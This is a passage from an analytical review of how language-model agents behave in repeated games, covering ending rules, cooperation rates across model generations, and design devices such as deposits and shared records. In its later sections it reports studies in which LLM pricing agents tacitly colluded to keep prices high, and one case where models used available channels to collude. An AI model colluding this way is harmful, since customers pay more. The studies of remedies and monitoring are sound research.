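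Games whose end is not mentioned don't show how language models would play under a random ending, because each model may have played as if the game had a different length. One might play as if the game had no end, while another might play as if it had ten rounds, because many published experiments use ten.

The audit found a second error that could easily be mistaken for endgame defection. The researchers had limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model, often reached the limit before giving its move. The software recorded these blank answers as defections, which affected 1,498 of the model's 1,920 moves. As a result, overall cooperation appeared to fall to 76 percent as the match went on, and the first version credited Kimi K2 with "strategic defection timing". Pechon-Elkins and Chun have withdrawn that claim.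 Affonso allowed longer answers and excluded the fewer than 1 percent that software could not interpret.

The corrected data allow a rough comparison with Affonso's results for GPT-5 Mini, which took part in both studies. The seven models made about 10,500 usable moves in the 15-round matches, of which no more than about 1,150 were defections. GPT-5 Mini made about 1,900 of the moves, so even if every defection was its own, it cooperated at least about 40 percent of the time. In Affonso's games with a known end, it cooperated 6 percent of the time overall, and only about 10 percent when its partner had just cooperated. The hidden end may explain part of the difference, but so may the messages and the fact that Affonso's results also cover other games.

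### Large changes between model generations

Cooperation also changed sharply from one version of a model to the next. Here are Affonso's overall rates for successive models of similar size, combining all rounds, opponents and cooperation games:

| Model line | Percentage of cooperation |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Mini | GPT-4o: 50; GPT-4.1: 39; GPT-5: 6 |
| OpenAI, Nano | GPT-4.1: 15; GPT-5: 2 |
| OpenAI, full size | GPT-4.1: 54; GPT-5.3: 23; GPT-5.4: 48 |
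| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0: 8; Gemini 2.5: 29; Gemini 3: 57 |
| Google, Pro | Gemini 3: 56; Gemini 3.1: 36 |
| Anthropic, Sonnet | Claude 4.5: 69; Claude 4.6: 71 |
| Anthropic, Opus | Claude 4.5: 70; Claude 4.6: 72 |

Only the smaller models show the pattern Affonso emphasises, in which cooperation fell in OpenAI's models and rose in Google's. Among the larger ones, cooperation more than doubled between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 and fell by about 20 points between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The overall rates of Anthropic's models barely changed, but at the end of the match Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated almost twice as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

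Affonso overstates the effect of replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini. He writes that the new model would defect 33 times as often, but if cooperation falls from 50 to 6 percent, defection rises from 50 to 94 percent, which is less than double. The 33 comes from dividing GPT-4o Mini's cooperation rate by GPT-5 Nano's, and GPT-5 Nano is a smaller model than GPT-5 Mini.

Comparisons between Affonso's two groups of models are also difficult because a conditional cooperator's rate depends on its opponents. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 40 percent of the time, about 30 points less than the larger Claude models, and Affonso suggests that more capable models from Anthropic cooperate more. But Haiku's opponents included models that almost always defected. After the first round, Haiku's partner had cooperated in the previous round half of the time, compared with 72 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. If Haiku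 had responded in the same way to partners as cooperative as Opus's, it would have cooperated in about 51 percent of rounds after the first, rather than 37 percent, closing nearly half of the gap with Opus. This estimate is rough because a partner's cooperation depends partly on the model's own earlier moves.

Affonso attributes the differences between developers mainly to how they train their models after the initial stage of learning from text. The study compares finished models, so it can't establish which part of the training matters. None of the experiments in this section includes a model released after April 2026. A single update can change cooperation by 20 points or more, so these results are a poor guide to how later models will play.

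### Matches played one after another

People who play many ten-round matches tend to learn to defect earlier in the match. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, May 2026) tests whether language models do the same. Five copies of a model play a series of episodes, and in each episode every pair plays one ten-round match at the standard payoffs. The players don't know whether they have met their current partner before, but they see how often players cooperated and defected in earlier episodes. The researchers record the round in which each player first defects and check whether it comes earlier from one episode to the next.

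In some societies, two of the five players or all five receive instructions to keep cooperating and not to retaliate. These players stand in for the persistent cooperators whom Mao and colleagues found among people. The models, such as Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and DeepSeek-R1 (7 billion), are small and have publicly available weights.

The design leaves out when earlier partners defected, which seems important to people's learning. The models receive only the total numbers of cooperative and uncooperative moves. A low total of uncooperative moves could mean that players defected early in a few matches or late in many, so a model can't infer from it which round to pre-empt. The models' weights also don't change between matches, so they can learn only from the prompt.

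In their wider set of tests, Jung and colleagues report that ordinary instruction-tuned models were often reluctant to retaliate, which made them easy to exploit. Reasoning models tended to give too much weight to the immediate payoff. After a brief reminder to maximise their total payoff over all rounds, several reasoning models became more willing to cooperate with partners who also cooperated. Apparently, they could take later rounds into account but didn't do so unprompted.

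### Familiar games and worthless points

Language models' training text probably contains many examples of the prisoner's dilemma. Labelling the moves J and F removes the words "cooperate" and "defect", but the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 are easy to recognise. A model that recognises them could defect because textbooks call defection the dominant strategy, or copy its partner because many accounts praise tit-for-tat. Researchers can make a memorised answer less useful by changing the payoffs or, as Payne and Alloui-Cros did in 2025, the chance that a match will end.

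Zheng and colleagues' results for rock-paper-scissors suggest that knowing a game's textbook solution can hide a weakness in responding to an actual opponent. One of their scripted opponents usually repeated its move after losing, and after winning it usually switched to the move that its last one beats. Against this script, people won an average of six more rounds than they lost, while the models lost about six more than they won. DeepSeek-R1, which chose the textbook solution of defecting in every one-round prisoner's dilemma, lost 20 more rounds than it won in 50-round matches.

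Small changes in wording can affect play as much as the rules do. Pechon-Elkins and Chun described a bluffing game to two models in three ways that were meant to be equivalent. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed in 58 or 59 percent of the relevant rounds each time, but GPT-4o Mini's rate rose from 8 percent with the original description to about 66 percent with the other two. Only the original used the word "bluff", and the other two drew more attention to the room for exaggeration, so the cause is unclear. Affonso planned to vary the cover story and the stated goal but did not do so at scale, so the last-round figures may depend on the prompt's wording. Zheng and colleagues told each model that it was a student at the University of California, Los Angeles, taking part in a research project, so some of its moves may be predictions of what such a student would do.

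Finally, human subjects receive money for their points, but a model gains nothing from them, so it may have no reason to prefer 5 points to 3. Teo's neutral prompt explains how players earn tokens without asking the model to earn as many as possible, so a model that contributes in the final round isn't failing at a task it was given. When Teo described the other players as rivals and asked the models to maximise their own earnings, the larger models contributed less.

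Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by stating a goal in the prompt. A model that then cooperates in a known last round has either misunderstood the game or failed to follow its instructions. But the experiment no longer measures how readily the model cooperates without a stated goal.

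## Designing settings in which AI agents meet repeatedly

Anyone designing a setting in which AI agents meet repeatedly has to decide when the interaction ends, how much each round is worth, and what the agents can find out about one another. Theory and experiments offer some guidance, though much of the evidence comes from studies of people. The right choices also depend on whether cooperation between the agents would hurt anyone else.

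### The ending rule

If the designer wants agents to cooperate, a random ending has the strongest theoretical support, provided that the chance of another round is at least g/(1 + g). The experimental support is narrower. People cooperated more under a random ending in Dal Bó's short matches, but not in the longer matches run by Normann and Wallace or by Bigoni and colleagues.

How a prompt describes a game's length can change how language models play, even when the actual length stays the same. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), pairs of agents chose in each period between attacking and doing nothing. An agent did best by attacking a peaceful partner, but both did better if neither attacked than if both did. Every game lasted at most ten periods. When the prompt described the number of periods as unknown, 65 percent of 80 games ended in an attack. When it gave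 the number as exactly ten, all 80 did. Anthropic's Sonnet model went from no attacks in 20 games to an attack in every game.

With a known end, 60 of the 80 attacks came in the first period and one came in the tenth. Backward induction appeared in 27 percent of the agents' written explanations, compared with 1 percent when the length was unknown. However, any attack ended the game, so a victim could never retaliate, and the prompt ranked the outcomes without giving their values. The experiment is good evidence that announcing the end can change what these models do, but weaker evidence about an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma.

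If agents aren't told when a game will end, they have to guess, so the effect on their behavior is hard to predict. In Chupilkin's games of unknown length, some agents took the uncertainty as a reason to try cooperating, while others attacked immediately.

A designer who announces a random ending should avoid a publicly known upper limit, because agents that reason exactly can work backward from it. The designer can draw each match's length in advance from the announced distribution and play every round. Few matches will be very long. At δ = 0.95, only about one in 170 lasts more than 100 rounds. If a limit is unavoidable, the agents need some other reason to cooperate when they reach it.

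### How many rounds to plan for

Rearranging the formula for the required-belief index gives the expected number of rounds, L, that a designer needs:

L = 1 + g + ℓ(1 − p)/p

Here p is the index, which measures how confident an agent must be in its partner to cooperate. A designer who expects the agents to be suspicious should choose a low p. The table applies the formula to the standard example and to two games that experimenters have used with people.

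| Game | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard example (g = 1, ℓ = 0.5) | 2 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| Embrey and colleagues' difficult game (g = 3, ℓ = 2.83) | 4 | 6.8 | 29.5 |
| Blonski and colleagues' game (g = 1, ℓ = 8) | 2 | 10 | 74 |

In the last game, two expected rounds are enough for an agent that is certain of its partner, but a suspicious agent needs 74 because it loses so much if exploited. Reducing this loss, ℓ, for example by insuring agents against exploitation, can therefore do more to sustain cooperation than adding rounds.

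For a match with a known end, the designer should add however many final rounds the agents are likely to lose to defection.

The index predicts the first moves of experienced people fairly well, but it is less reliable for language models. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, some models ignored the chance of another round. Designers should treat these lengths as starting points for their own tests.

### Two purchasing agents

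Suppose two hospitals each use a purchasing agent that tries to maximise its own hospital's savings. Every week, each agent either releases surplus supplies to the other hospital or holds them back. If both release, each hospital saves $300. If both hold back, each saves $100. If only one releases, its hospital saves nothing and the other saves $500. These are the payoffs from the standard example, in hundreds of dollars.

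The hospitals first sign a contract for exactly 20 weeks. Releasing throughout would save each of them $6,000. Agents that reason back from week 20 to week 1 hold back every week and save $2,000. Agents that reason back only one step hold back only in week 20 and save $5,800. The cost of a known end therefore depends heavily on how far back the agents reason, and the evidence on that is mixed. Gemini 3 Pro mostly waited until the last round to defect in Affonso's games, whereas most of Chupilkin's agents attacked in the first period.

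Now suppose the contract continues after each week with probability 0.95, which also gives 20 weeks on average. The table shows what an agent whose partner uses grim trigger gains or loses, from the week it first holds back, compared with continuing to release.

| First holds back in | Known 20 weeks | Random ending |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | −$3,600 | −$3,600 |
| Week 10 | −$1,800 | −$3,600 |
| Week 20 | +$200 | −$3,600 |

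The two contracts give the same incentive in week 1, but only the random ending keeps it at full strength.

The drawback is that the hospitals can't know how long a contract will last. One in 20 ends after one week, about half end within 14 weeks, and one in 13 runs past 50. If the hospitals also announced that no contract could outlast a 52-week budget year, agents that reason exactly would hold back from the start, even though only about 7 percent of contracts would reach the limit.

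The size of each week's exchange matters too. In a week when the hospitals exchange ten times the usual supplies, holding back gains $2,000. Under the random ending, the expected loss of $3,800 in later weeks still exceeds this gain. Under the fixed contract, later losses exceed it only while more than ten weeks remain, so the hospitals should schedule large exchanges early.

### Securing a last round

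If the contract must end in week 20, each hospital can pay a $250 deposit into an account that neither controls. If a hospital's agent holds back, the hospital loses its deposit, unless the other agent held back in an earlier week.

With the deposit, an agent whose partner releases in week 20 gets $300 by releasing and $500 − $250 = $250 by holding back. If the partner holds back, the agent gets nothing by releasing and loses $150 by holding back. Releasing is better either way, so both agents can expect cooperation in week 20 as long as nobody has held back before. Holding back in week 19 would put that cooperation at risk, and the same reasoning extends back to week 1. Backward induction therefore leads to cooperation in every week, and the same $250 deposit is enough for a contract of any length.

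The exception for retaliation is essential. Without it, an agent could hold back in week 18, lose its deposit, and go on holding back for two more weeks while its partner kept releasing to protect its own $250. The first agent would make $1,250 over the three weeks instead of $900. The scheme also needs a reliable judge. If the judge catches only half the violations, each deposit must be more than $400.

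Delayed payment has a similar effect and requires no money up front. Suppose the account keeps $15 of each hospital's savings every week and pays it out when the contract ends. By week 20, an agent that holds back would forfeit $285, more than the $200 it would gain. But it has nothing to forfeit in week 1, so holding back from the start remains an equilibrium.

The hospitals can also reduce the stakes towards the end. Shrinking only the last exchange moves the problem to week 19, so they have to reduce the stakes gradually. If the last three exchanges are a half, a quarter and an eighth of the usual size, a deposit of just over $25 makes it an equilibrium for both hospitals to cooperate throughout. It is again also an equilibrium for both to hold back, because such a small deposit does not outweigh the risk of being exploited in a full-sized week.

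A chance of renewal may make a deposit unnecessary. Suppose every 20-week contract has a fixed chance of being followed by another, and the agents learn the outcome only after week 20. Grim trigger is an equilibrium if that chance is at least g/(T + g), or 1/21 here. A 5 percent chance is enough because a renewed contract is worth so much. Overlapping contracts are even safer. If a second contract starts in week 15, an agent tempted to hold back in the last week of the first already has 14 more weeks to lose. But overlapping only postpones the problem if the agents know which contract will be the last.

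The support for these devices comes from calculations, not trials with purchasing agents, and the calculations assume that the agents respond to the money at stake.

### What counts as the same partner

All of these incentives work only if whoever gains from a defection today also bears the consequences later. That is usually the case with people, but an operator can copy an AI agent, rename it, erase its memory or replace it with a new version.

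If a hospital runs ten copies of its agent and one of them cheats, the other nine may keep their good reputations while the hospital keeps the savings. Partners should therefore keep one record for the whole hospital. Free renaming is worse, because an agent could hold back every week and return each time under a new name. Requiring a deposit of more than $200 for each new name would remove the profit.

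Resets weaken punishment. Suppose that after each round there is a probability r that the agents lose their record of the past and start again by cooperating. Grim trigger is then an equilibrium if

δ(1 − r) ≥ g/(1 + g).

With the hospitals' δ of 0.95, cooperation can survive even if 47 percent of weeks end in a reset. If every week ends in one, each week is a one-shot encounter. Losing notes can also make agents less competent. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested agents that set prices for a firm without competitors. The agents found the best price in all 12 runs when they could pass notes to themselves from round to round, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers cleared the notes.

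Cooperation can change sharply from one model generation to the next, so a new version may not cooperate as its predecessor did, even if it inherits the predecessor's record. Partners should know when a replacement has happened. A replacement date announced in advance can also act as a known last round if the outgoing agent's goal covers only results before that date, or if its partner expects the new version to ignore past behaviour. An agent whose goal is the hospital's long-run savings has no such reason to defect.

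### A shared record in the form of gossip

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (February 2026), Zhu, Lin and colleagues tested a shared record with groups of nine language-model agents. In each of 36 rounds, one agent could give up 1 point so that another gained 5. No pair met twice. In the gossip condition, the recipient then posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism.

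The prompts told every agent to be self-interested, far-sighted and rational. In the finite case they gave the length as exactly 36 rounds, and in the infinite case they described the rounds as continuing indefinitely, although the researchers stopped after 36 there too. Here is the percentage of decisions in which the donor helped:

| Model | Finite, gossip | Infinite, no gossip | Infinite, gossip |
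|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0 | 0 | 94 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 96 | 36 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0 | 8 | 60 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 54 | 0 | 94 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0 | 0 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 0 | 69 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 98 |

In the finite case without gossip, seven of the models never helped. The published figures for the eighth, GPT-4o Mini, duplicate its results from another game. Most models, then, cooperated only when there was a record and the game had no known end, as theory predicts. GPT-4o Mini and LLaMA 4 Maverick helped even when the game had a known end, which Zhu and colleagues regard as irrational for agents with these instructions.

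The averages are imprecise because each comes from five runs, with standard errors as high as 24 percentage points. Gossip was also less reliable in a second game, a prisoner's dilemma among five agents with g and ℓ both equal to 0.25. With an infinite horizon and gossip, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner still cooperated every time, but LLaMA 4 Maverick cooperated only 17 percent of the time.

The record worked fairly well even when some agents behaved badly. When one agent always defected, the others helped it less and less. When two attackers praised each other and slandered everyone else, agents based on most models still earned more than the attackers. Replacing the messages with a 1 or 0 sharply reduced cooperation unless the agents had agreed on what the numbers meant, and several models did worse even then.

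The theory behind the experiment is less secure. Zhu and colleagues prove that honest gossip can support cooperation, but in their proof a recipient does equally well by lying or telling the truth. Their strategy shares the flaw of plain image scoring and, like the deposits, needs an exception for justified refusals. They also warn that operators could use such records to spread false accusations or exclude agents unfairly.

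### When cooperation harms others

The hospitals' cooperation harms nobody, but when two sellers cooperate by keeping prices high, their customers pay more. A designer who wants competition may prefer short, anonymous or single encounters.

Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. The agents couldn't communicate, but they saw each other's past prices. Their instructions were to seek long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. The competitive price was 1.47, and the price that maximised joint profit was 1.92. When told in their prompt that lower prices sell more units, the agents charged 1.69 on average near the end. When warned instead against undermining profitability, they charged even more and earned close to the monopoly profit. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 agents given the second prompt averaged 1.79, so the problem persists several model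 generations later.

Fear of retaliation seems to be part of why the agents set high prices. When Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, its next price rose by about 5 percent of the monopoly mark-up. Agents also had a weak tendency to follow a rival's price changes. Unlike pricing programs that learn by trial and error, these agents did not need long training. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports that agents selling several goods divided the markets between them.

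In theory, making future profits matter less should lower prices. Fish and colleagues tried this by telling agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, but the average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents wrote about price wars more often. Every run lasted 300 rounds, so the experiment can't show whether shorter contracts would lower prices more. Hiding rivals' identities and past prices would make price cuts harder to punish, but some learning programs keep prices high even when they can't punish price cuts.

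In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and tested three other remedies. The table shows the average price on a scale from 0 (the competitive price) to 1 (the monopoly price).

| Remedy | Prompt stressing profitability | Prompt mentioning lower prices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Warning that someone is monitoring the market | 0.24 | −0.04 |
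| Damages deducted from profits | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| A third seller with random prices | −0.37 | −0.57 |

The damages grew with the size and persistence of the overcharge, and the agents saw their reduced profits but not the formula. The damages made cooperation less profitable, the opposite of the hospitals' deposit. The third seller had the largest effect, but it also took customers from the other two, so Garra had to measure those prices against a different competitive benchmark. The ranking of the remedies is tentative because each combination had only seven runs.

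Many of the same tools can help or harm, depending on who loses when agents cooperate. Allowing public messages reduced attacks in Chupilkin's games from 65 to 42.5 percent, but Fish and colleagues cite an experiment by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, in which models used the available channels to collude. A shared record of past actions would help the hospitals' patients by showing who released supplies, but it would also help a cartel by showing who cut prices.

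### What an evaluator should report

Readers can't interpret a cooperation rate unless they know what the agents believed about the end. Evaluators should therefore report the horizon in the prompt separately from the number of rounds they ran:

| Experiment | Horizon as told | Horizon as run |
|---|---|---|
| Chupilkin, unknown length | Unknown | At most 10 periods |
| Chupilkin, known length | Exactly 10 periods | At most 10 periods |
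| Zhu and colleagues, finite | Exactly 36 rounds | 36 rounds |
| Zhu and colleagues, infinite | Continues indefinitely | 36 rounds |

The wording also matters because agents may notice a contradiction. Nine agents form only 36 pairs, so a game in which no pair meets twice can't continue past round 36. The prompt didn't state the group's size, but an agent could have counted the names in the public messages.

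Evaluators should report the last few rounds separately from the rest. In a 20-round match, agents that cooperate for 18 rounds and then defect twice have a cooperation rate of 90 percent, and so do agents that defect at random one time in ten. Evaluators should also report the first round separately. In Chupilkin's games with a known end, either last-period defection or immediate attack could have produced the overall result of 100 percent conflict, and only the timing shows that most agents attacked immediately.

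Evaluators should run several matches and report how behaviour changes from one to the next, because a single match can't show whether agents learn to defect earlier, as people do. They should also state whether agents keep their memory between matches, whether they meet the same partners again, and whether any model's version changed between matches.
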